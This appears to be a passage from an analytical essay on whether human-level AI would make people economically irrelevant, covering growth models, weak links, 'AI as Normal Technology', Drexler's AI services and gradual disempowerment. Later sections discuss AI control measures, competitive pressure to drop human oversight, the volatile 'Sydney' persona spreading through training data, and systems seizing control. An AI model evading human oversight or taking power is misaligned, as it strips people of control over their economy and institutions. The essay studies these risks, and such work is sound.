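Suppose AI becomes very good at designing drugs, materials and power stations, and raises economic growth from 2% a year to 10%. People still run the trials, build the power stations and choose the projects, because the AI can't. After thirty years they are about 17 times as rich. This AI is transformative, though people are as necessary as before. The example doesn't test the central claim, because the AI is not human-level. But Karnofsky allows that even AI able to do all of a scientist's work might make faster progress alongside human scientists. If that stayed true for a century after human-level AI, the central claim would be false even though AI had thoroughly transformed the world.

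Machines could also displace people without speeding up growth. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, point out that bottlenecks could remain even if machines did everything and a superintelligence existed. Power stations, for example, face physical limits on how much heat they can turn into useful work. Suppose every product needs a fixed amount of energy, and the energy supply can grow by only 2% a year. Machines that use little energy themselves could then take over all jobs, research and decisions while output grew by 2% a year, which is a normal rate.

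By Karnofsky's definitions this would probably still be transformative AI, since the machines could do most jobs and the end of human relevance would surely rank with the Industrial Revolution. So the central claim neither implies faster growth nor follows from it, but if it came true, that would almost certainly count as a transformation in his broader sense.

In 1965, the economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon expected something like the second case, though he thought nearly all the gains would go to workers. He thought computers would be able to do anything a person can, but he didn't expect productivity to accelerate greatly. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), the Yale economist William Nordhaus objects that Simon wrongly assumed capital's share of income would stay almost constant. Nordhaus thinks productivity would probably accelerate greatly if computers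 could duplicate people.

### How full automation speeds up growth

Writers on AI usually call growth "explosive" when world output rises by about 30% a year or more. At 30%, output doubles every 2.6 years and grows nearly fourteenfold in a decade. By comparison, American growth has averaged roughly 2% a year for 150 years (Jones 2026, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*).

The usual argument for explosive growth is that investment can keep adding machines but not workers. A firm that keeps buying machines without hiring anyone soon gets less from each extra machine, because nobody is free to run it. If machines did all the work, including running other machines, twice as many machines would produce twice as much. Economists write this as Y = AK, where Y is output, K is the stock of machines and other capital, and A is how much a unit of capital produces in a year.

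If people invest a fraction s of output and a fraction δ of the capital wears out each year, then dK/dt = sAK − δK, so capital grows at a rate of sA − δ. If technology also raises A at a rate of g, then

growth of output = g + sA − δ.

The table shows growth when people invest 20% of output, 5% of capital wears out each year and technology improves by 1% a year.

| Yearly output per $1 of capital | Time for capital to produce its own value | Growth of output |
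|---|---|---|
| $0.40 | 2.5 years | 4% |
| $1.00 | 1 year | 16% |
| $1.70 | 7 months | 30% |

The first row uses roughly the current ratio of output to capital in rich economies. At that ratio, full automation removes the limit on growth but doesn't produce 30% growth by itself. Capital would also have to become about four times as productive, or people would have to invest much more. Investing four fifths of output at the same ratio would give 28% growth.

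Because A keeps rising, growth in this model keeps accelerating. Aghion and his co-authors call this a "Type I" explosion, in which the growth rate rises without limit but output stays finite. If machines also did all the research, and each discovery made later ones easier, output would become infinite by a definite date. That "Type II" explosion is a finite-time singularity like the ones in Solomonoff's and Moravec's equations.

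Aghion and colleagues also show that a singularity might not need full automation. In one of their examples, automating half of production and half of research is sufficient if new ideas raise output strongly enough. But the example assumes that firms can fairly easily make up for a shortage of one task with more of another. Much of the disagreement about AI and growth is about that assumption.

### Weak links

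Economists measure this flexibility by the elasticity of substitution. If it is above 1, people switch so heavily to whatever has become cheaper that its share of their spending grows, and if it is below 1, that share shrinks. Nordhaus concludes that fast progress in computing would raise growth, perhaps enormously, in the first case but would eventually have little effect on it in the second.

Farming is an example of the second case. It has become far more productive, but its share of the economy has fallen towards zero, because people don't want a hundred times as much food. Spending moves to things that are still expensive to produce, an effect called Baumol's cost disease. Aghion and colleagues therefore expect growth to depend on "what is essential and yet hard to improve", or the tasks called weak links. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least*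 (2026) traces the idea to the economist Michael Kremer's "O-ring" model, named after the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986.

The effect is easiest to see when firms must combine two equally important tasks in fixed proportion. Suppose each experiment in a laboratory needs one hour of planning and one hour at the bench. A hundred people working eight hours a day, half of them on each task, complete 400 experiments. If AI makes planning a thousand times faster, each experiment needs only 1.001 hours of work, and the laboratory can complete 799 a day by moving almost all the planners to the bench. Even instant planning would only raise this to 800, so output can at most double.

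If the planners can't learn bench work, output doesn't rise, because the fifty people at the bench still complete 400 experiments. Their work becomes more valuable, though. If the laboratory sells an experiment for $200, the hour of planning and the hour at the bench could each earn $100 before the change. Afterwards planning costs almost nothing, so if the price holds, the hour at the bench could earn nearly $200.

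Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, give a more general formula. If tasks that account for a share s of the economy become infinitely productive, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, then output is multiplied by

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)).

| Tasks that become infinitely productive | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of the economy) | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
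| Work done with the mind (a third) | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Everything except 5% | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

Jones and Tonetti prefer a σ of 0.3, at which infinitely productive mental work enlarges the economy by less than a fifth. The formula holds the output of all other tasks fixed, so it leaves out what displaced workers could add by moving to those tasks. In the laboratory, that added work made the difference between no gain and a doubling. The table also shows how much the gain depends on σ, especially once machines can do nearly everything.

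History gives some support to the weak-links argument. Jones observes that desktop computers have 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but that people are not 100 million times as productive, partly because they still have to decide what to compute. He and Tonetti also estimate that most American productivity growth since 1950 came from giving machines new tasks. If firms had automated no further tasks after 1950 but had kept improving the machines they already used, at least 87% of the growth up to 2023 would have disappeared.

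That estimate is shaky because Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT to estimate when firms automated each task, which they call a "heroic measurement". They find that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have. If the true pace of automation was half what ChatGPT's estimates imply, this minimum falls to 0.1 points.

### Growth to 2060 and beyond

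Jones and Tonetti then simulate the future in a model where automation produces ideas and ideas lead to more automation. If machines keep improving at their historical pace, annual growth rises from 2% to only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than on the present trend. If machines everywhere improve as fast as in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060, unless people remain essential for some task. The paper is preliminary, and its numbers may change.

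*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes much of the gap between economists' and AI researchers' forecasts to weak links. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026), a blogger's reply to a talk by Jones, forecasts growth of at least 30% by 2040 because automation could come sooner than even the fast simulation assumes. That is a fair criticism of the historical simulation in particular, because the past pace of automation is a poor guide to what would happen once one kind of machine could do every intellectual task.

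Conversable Economist, whose writer edits the journal that published Jones's essay, reads it as a strong case for modest growth effects over the next decade or two. But Jones himself considers an acceleration "distinctly possible" and warns that weak links may delay the benefits of AI while bringing the dangers sooner. A chain fails when one link breaks, so an AI that was superhuman only at software could still do great damage by helping someone hack the financial system.

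The most important result for human relevance concerns the distant future. Jones and Tonetti run the historical simulation three times. In the first run machines eventually do every task, in the second people always keep 3% of them, and in the third the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero but never reaches it. Capital ends up with all income in the first run and none in the second, because everything machines do becomes so cheap that spending goes to the tasks people still perform. The growth paths are indistinguishable for the next 75 years, so growth alone wouldn't show during that time which outcome was coming.

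### Nordhaus's tests

Nordhaus proposed tests of whether an economic singularity, a sharp and continuing acceleration of growth, is approaching. The underlying model assumes that firms can substitute information capital, such as computers and software, for labour with an elasticity of 1.25, and that technology makes capital 10% more productive every year. According to Hanson's summary in *Failed Singularity Model* on Overcoming Bias, capital's share of income slowly rises and growth accelerates, even though the rate of innovation does not increase.

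The tests look for signs of this in American data. Productivity growth should be accelerating, but it was slowing, according to *[Link post] Are we approaching the singularity?*, a forum discussion of the paper. Capital's share of income should be rising towards 100%. Hanson counted six predictions, and the best estimates for four of them pointed in the opposite direction. A commenter in the same discussion counted seven tests, of which five failed and two put the singularity more than a century away. Nordhaus concluded in 2015 that the singularity was "not near", and the final version of the paper appeared in 2021.

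More recent figures look slightly more favorable to the singularity on the capital test. In Jones and Tonetti's data for American private business, capital's share was 35% in 1950, 33% in both 1975 and 2000, and 42% in 2023. A straight line through the last two figures would reach 100% around 2170. But the share did not rise between 1950 and 2000, and the increase since then may have causes other than automation.

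Nordhaus's tests are decent evidence that computers had not started an economic singularity when he wrote, but weak evidence about what would follow human-level AI.

Nordhaus begins by describing the singularity as the point where people become "economically superfluous", meaning that they make no difference to economic performance. But he mostly tests for growth. The capital test comes closest to measuring people's economic relevance, because labour loses whatever share of income capital gains.

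### When people are not the weak link

Weak links can keep people economically relevant even when most work is automated. In one simulation by Aghion and colleagues, firms automate a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year, but labour still earns about two thirds of all income indefinitely because the few tasks left to people are essential and expensive. In the same model, labour's share falls to zero if automation is fast enough compared with investment.

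This protection lasts only while machines can't do the remaining tasks as cheaply as people can. The laboratory's bench workers doubled their pay because nobody else could do their work. A cheap robot that could do it would end that advantage, as in Hanson's wage argument. The laboratory might still grow slowly if it ran short of chemicals or electricity, but the owners of those supplies would receive the income from the shortage.

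Once AI reached human level, human labour would limit output only in physical work that robots could not yet do and in services where customers insisted on a human. The first limit would last until robots improved. The second could matter a lot, because if everything else became almost free, most spending might go on human carers, teachers and performers. People would then keep a large share of income, though machines could still do the research and make the decisions.

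Weak links therefore give more reason to expect slow progress toward human-level AI than a long lag after it. In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, most of the delay comes before machines can do every task. Once machines can do every task more cheaply than people, the model includes no mechanism that keeps people economically relevant.

Laws could keep human decisions relevant by requiring a person to approve every loan or prescription, for example. People would then be a bottleneck however capable the machines were. But this would work only if the people giving approval could refuse, and if governments could keep the rule despite competition from rivals that had dropped it.

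## Normal technology, AI services and gradual disempowerment

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect people to stay relevant for broader reasons than laws that require human approval. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that organisations will adopt AI slowly and will mostly want to keep control of it. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so AI could be normal in their sense and also transformative in Karnofsky's.

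### Invention, application and diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish three processes that people often group together as "AI progress". Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Application, which they call innovation, turns a method into a product. Diffusion spreads the product through the economy, often by changing firms, habits and laws. They expect diffusion to take decades, no matter how fast invention is.

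"AI as Normal Technology" takes the electrification of factories as its main precedent. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electricity had little visible effect on productivity. Factory owners at first simply swapped the steam engine for electric power and gained little. The big gains came after they rearranged whole factories around the production line, which also meant training and hiring workers differently.

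Safety concerns slow diffusion further. Narayanan and Kapoor listed about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour, such as whether someone will commit a crime, and found that most rely on decades-old statistical methods. More complex models can fail in ways that are hard to spot. The health software company Epic sold a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its predictions in testing relied partly on diagnoses doctors had already made.

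Slow diffusion alone doesn't refute the central claim. If human-level AI spread as slowly as electricity and people then lost their relevance, the lag would be about forty years, a borderline case of "a few decades". Electricity may also be a poor precedent for human-level AI. A machine that could do every intellectual task could help redesign the factory around itself, which an electric motor couldn't, and could learn a firm's unwritten knowledge much as a new employee does. Adoption would still have to wait for new buildings, new laws and customers' trust.

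### From doing the work to supervising it

Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with the central claim mainly about whether people will lose relevance. They accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but deny that this will make human labour superfluous. They expect that as machines take over tasks, people will spend more time specifying what they want and supervising the machines. They compare this with the Industrial Revolution, after which much factory work consisted of operating and monitoring machines.

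"AI as Normal Technology" recommends controlling AI with methods from safety engineering and computer security, such as audits, automatic shut-offs, limited access to sensitive systems and actions that people can reverse. It argues against requiring a person to approve every action, because that person would either approve actions without checking them or lose out to a less careful competitor. It predicts that market forces will be the main reason companies control their AI, because badly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be profitable.

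On whether a machine could do the supervising too, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that knowledge and tools limit human ability more than biology does, and that AI is one of those tools. They therefore compare AI acting alone with people using AI, and see few real tasks on which AI alone would be far ahead. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained teams at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests, and both predictions can be tested.

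*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, disputes six of Narayanan and Kapoor's theses, including slow diffusion. Scott Alexander, a blogger who co-wrote *AI 2027*, objected that evolution never selected people for accurate forecasting, so they are unlikely to be near the limit of forecasting ability. Narayanan and Kapoor quote this in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* and reply that they never meant people working without tools. They think a trained team using fairly simple tools can extract nearly everything that the available data reveal about an election.

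Narayanan and Kapoor's reply answers Alexander's point about evolution, but their comparison is still too generous to people. Someone who accepts whatever the AI recommends will do exactly as well as the AI. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that in chess a person working with a machine can hardly do better than the machine alone, and nobody would call that person relevant to the choice of move. The comparison should be between the AI alone and the AI with a person who sometimes overrules it.

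They also argue that people will move to new tasks as machines take over old ones. Hanson's wage argument would apply to the new tasks too if machines could do them.

### What they and their critics have written since

In the 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor said they expected the world of 2027 to look much like that of 2025, and that if they were wrong, they would probably be entirely wrong. Self-improving AI hardly affects their argument, because they think the obstacles to building and using powerful systems are largely outside the systems themselves. They described their view as both a prediction and a prescription.

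Kapoor and Narayanan have conceded a little in response to the advances of 2026. In May, they and three colleagues used *AI as Normal Technology*, the newsletter named after the essay, to examine Google's claim that a team of AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. They pointed out that the prompt was many thousands of lines long and that Google had released neither the code nor the logs. They still counted the experiment as part of "mounting evidence" that agents can work with little or no help for very long periods on certain kinds of tasks.

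In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote to machine-learning researchers in Seoul, Narayanan (2026) said the framework holds "unless and until" a discontinuity occurs, such as one caused by recursive self-improvement. But he didn't expect self-improvement to put everyone out of work. He distinguished it from humanlike AI, economically transformative AI and superintelligence, and argued that none of the four implies another. For example, AI that improves its own speed and efficiency might gain little creativity, because nobody knows how to score creativity automatically. A cure for cancer would still need clinical trials, which often take 10 to 15 years.

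He also presented new evidence about reliability from his team's tests of models that three leading companies had released over about two years. Accuracy rose dramatically, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. Benchmarks usually give the same score to two different kinds of agent with 70% accuracy. One succeeds every time on 70% of tasks, which makes it useful for those tasks. The other fails unpredictably on any task 30% of the time, so it has less than a 3% chance of getting ten tasks in a row right.

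Narayanan's examples from the job market are less convincing. He says AI came close to human quality in translation nearly a decade ago, yet the number of human translators has stayed about the same because there is practically no limit to how much people could translate. But the number of translators can stay constant while their share of all translation falls towards zero, as labour's share of income does in Restrepo's model. In software engineering, Narayanan estimates that writing and debugging code was only about a third of the work. Even instant coding would then raise output by at most half, and people would still decide what to build and answer for the result. This is good evidence that people remain relevant to software now, but not that they would after machines could do the other two thirds.

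Critics have attacked both the essay's economics and its conclusions about control. *AI is Not Normal Technology* suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true, which may be right but isn't evidence that the essay is wrong. *Lab vs. Life* identifies a more useful disagreement. In *AI 2027*, superintelligence emerges from a laboratory in relative isolation, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor expect progress to depend on repeated contact with real users. METR's findings at Anthropic are mostly about the laboratory, so they don't settle which view is right.

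The journalist Derek Thompson accepts that AI will affect jobs slowly but is much more worried about its dangerous uses. Kapoor and Narayanan agree that jobs and misuse need separate arguments, because an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. They rely on strengthening society's defences against misuse. Slow diffusion could likewise delay a gradual transfer of decisions to machines, but it gives little protection against a system that seizes control.

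The hardest criticism for them concerns what supervision would amount to. *Is "AI as Normal Technology" a misnomer?* describes an interview in which Narayanan seems to imagine chief executives handing most or all of their big decisions to AI. An executive who always followed the advice would still formally be in charge, like the minister who signs whatever the system drafts. Narayanan's answer in the 2026 keynote was that a future in which AI runs companies and hires and fires people would already be dystopian, even if the AI did what its designers intended, and that preventing it would take hard work on policy. On this view, people have to defend human control, and a reader can share that goal but doubt that they will succeed.

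### Drexler's services

Eric Drexler, whose plan to confine superhuman machines Vinge had criticised, later questioned whether anyone needed to build a single superhuman mind. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) observes that studies of superintelligence usually imagine a rational agent pursuing goals, an idea that began as an idealised model of human decision-makers. He instead proposes "comprehensive AI services", in which many systems would each perform a bounded task, such as translating a document or diagnosing a disease, and together would cover everything a general intelligence could do.

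Agents could exist in this world, but nothing would depend on them. Drexler describes agents as "a class of service-providing products", as quoted in the reference entry *Comprehensive AI services*. In his 2018 EA Global talk, *Reframing Superintelligence*, he argued that services are the short path to superintelligence.

In the abstract of *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler anticipates the "potentially thorough automation of human tasks", which include AI research. According to a summary of the report by the AI researcher Rohin Shah (2019), AI services would automate AI research and produce an intelligence explosion before anyone had built a single general agent. Drexler therefore accepts automated AI research as the trigger, as the forecasts of 2025 and 2026 do, but he also emphasises that human goals and preferences would guide AI development.

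For example, a health ministry might want a treatment for a disease. One service could search the literature, another could propose molecules and a third could plan the trials. None of them would need a lasting goal of its own. People would no longer be needed for much of the research, but the ministry would still choose the disease, the budget and whether to go ahead.

The main objection is that competition would push people out of the process. Suppose a project has 50 steps, the services take an hour for each, and a person takes a day to approve anything. The project would take about two days without approvals and about 52 if a person had to approve every step.

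| Human approval | Time when a step takes an hour | Time when a step takes a minute |
|---|---|---|
| After every step | 52 days | 50 days |
| At the start and the end only | 4 days | 2 days |
| None | 2 days | 50 minutes |

If machines take an hour per step, a firm that leaves the two most important decisions to humans takes only about twice as long as a rival that leaves them none. If machines take a minute per step, it takes almost 60 times as long. Human decisions therefore slow a firm more, relative to its rival, as machines get faster. The pressure to hand over decisions would be weaker in work that has to wait for something else anyway, such as a five-year medical trial, where two days for approvals hardly matter.

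Customers may also want to delegate more than Drexler's model suggests. Someone who wants to make money might rather have one agent earn it with almost no supervision than give instructions to a hundred services. Drexler's model allows such agents, but it contains no obvious reason why they would stay marginal if they were more profitable.

Alexander (2019), in *Review of Eric Drexler, Reframing Superintelligence*, thought services could be safer and easier to control, but still worried that malicious people could misuse them. Four years after the report, in a piece also called *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler judged that his abstract model fitted the AI of that time quite well, although language models were very different from anything he had expected. A single system that translates, writes code and gives medical advice is less specialised than a set of separate services, but people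 can still use it for one bounded task at a time, so its generality alone doesn't refute his model.

### How people could lose influence gradually

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control without an intelligence explosion and without any AI system trying to take power. The economy, culture and the state serve people fairly well today, partly because people vote and choose what to buy. The paper's central argument is that these systems also serve people because they need people to function. If machines replaced people in most roles, people would lose the influence that comes from being needed, and voting and buying would have less effect too.

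People can buy what they want mainly because they are paid for their work. Labour has received around 60% of American output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of output. If machines did the work, households would no longer get most of their money from wages, and firms would produce for whoever had the money instead. Managers would also hand more decisions about investment, hiring and suppliers to AI, because firms that insisted on strict human oversight would be slower. Workers who expected machines to take their jobs would have less reason to train for those jobs, which would make the workers even easier to replace.

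Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, people may grow richer while controlling a shrinking share of the economy. Suppose people direct the whole economy at first, and it then grows by 20% a year while the part they direct grows by 5%. After 30 years they direct about four times as much as before, but less than 2% of the total. In the absolute case, machines outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people can no longer afford necessities.

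Wages could be a misleading warning sign. In the paper's simplified model, they rise at first as automation spreads, then collapse before machines have taken over every task, so a government that waited for wages to fall would act late.

Ideas have so far needed human minds to spread, so culture depends on people. An ideology that ruined its followers tended to die out with them. AI systems can now write stories, recommend them and keep people company, so ideas could increasingly spread because they are easy for AI systems to reproduce. An early example is "Sydney", an emotionally volatile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. News reports and posts about Sydney became training data for later models, and a few lines of prompting can bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies. The harm was small, but the pattern survived largely because machines reproduce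 it easily.

States need their citizens' taxes, labour and military service. Historically, this gave rulers reasons to provide schools and extend political rights. Countries funded by oil revenue depend less on their citizens and often answer to them less, and a state funded by taxes on AI companies might behave similarly. Soldiers and police can also refuse to fire on a crowd, which limits what a government can order. Automated forces would remove that limit and could stop a protest before it began. If AI systems also drafted and interpreted the laws, citizens might need other AI systems to understand their own rights.

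### How the losses reinforce one another

People normally expect one of these systems to correct another. If companies stop paying workers, for instance, the state can tax the companies and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues answer that this would move the problem to the state, because citizens would go from funding the state to depending on it, just when it needed them less. A state with the power to protect people from harmful AI-made culture would also have more power over what they read and believe.

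Influence can also do harm. Companies that profit from replacing people can spend their profits on lobbying and advertising, much as the tobacco industry did for decades, and win rules that let them replace more people. States that compete for military and economic advantage have their own reasons to allow this replacement. People with AI companions may oppose restrictions on AI for personal reasons.

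Kulveit and colleagues argue that making each AI system obey its user wouldn't be enough to prevent gradual disempowerment. If a thousand firms each had a perfectly obedient AI that cut costs by replacing staff, every manager would get what they asked for, but the combined effect could be an economy that none of them wanted.

### Objections to gradual disempowerment

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the mechanisms in two gradual accounts, one by Kulveit and colleagues and the other by Kasirzadeh. It points out that such accounts assume AI progress continues uninterrupted while people gradually lose power. This is a weakness, because mass unemployment or the loss of political rights could provoke strikes, bans or wars long before the process was complete. Such a crisis might stop the process or end in a sudden seizure of power. Kulveit and colleagues reply in part that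 automated security forces could suppress resistance, but until those forces existed, governments would still depend on human soldiers and police.

The oil comparison is also less conclusive than it looks. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and remains one, so institutions can survive a large income that doesn't come from citizens' work. Pensioners do little paid work in most rich countries but have a lot of political influence because they vote. So people don't automatically lose power when the economy depends less on their work. These examples are only partly reassuring, though, because Norway still needs workers, and other people staff and defend the states pensioners live in.

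Narayanan and Kapoor reply to the argument from competition. Companies have often raced to cut costs at the expense of safety, as in meatpacking, mining and steamboats, until regulation made them pay for the harm. In self-driving cars, the cautious Waymo has done better than its more reckless rivals. This is good evidence that competition doesn't always reward the least careful firm. But Waymo also replaced the driver, so rules that make AI safe don't necessarily keep people in their roles. Narayanan and Kapoor also don't analyze military AI, where the pressure to delegate may be greatest.

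Another possible reply is that people with obedient and very capable AI advisers could ask them how to avoid losing power. The advice might be excellent, and it would make people much more likely to notice the change. But knowing the danger doesn't remove the competition between countries that Vinge described.

### Which part of the central claim each account changes

| Account | Does human-level AI arrive? | Do people lose relevance? | How long does it take? |
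|---|---|---|---|
| Normal technology | AI becomes far more advanced, but people using AI keep up with it | No, they specify and supervise | Decades for AI to spread, with no forecast beyond that |
| AI services | Yes, spread across many services | In much of research, but not in decisions | Research may speed up quickly, while human decisions have no end date |
| Gradual disempowerment | Machines come to compete with people in almost every role | Yes, in the economy, culture and the state | No stated period |

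Drexler's account contradicts the central claim most directly, because in it machines can do everything people do and people still make the decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a world in which the claim might never be tested, since AI could be far more capable than today's and still fall short of human level at some tasks. They explicitly decline to predict what comes after it.

Kulveit and colleagues agree with the central claim about the outcome but not necessarily about the lag. In the earlier example, with growth of 20% and 5%, the human share of the economy halves about every five years. If the economy grew by 5% a year and the part that people direct grew by 2%, the human share would halve about every 24 years, and people would still direct about a twentieth of the economy after a century. If human-level AI arrived at the start of that century, the central claim would be false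 even though people were steadily losing influence.

All three worlds would have human supervisors for some time, so counting supervisors wouldn't show which world was coming. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking what share of major corporate decisions AI systems mainly make and how much money those systems spend without supervision. It would also help to record how often people overrule the systems, whether their decisions stand and whether the results improve. A supervisor who never overrules a system may have an excellent system or no real power, so regulators would also need to test whether the supervisor could overrule it.
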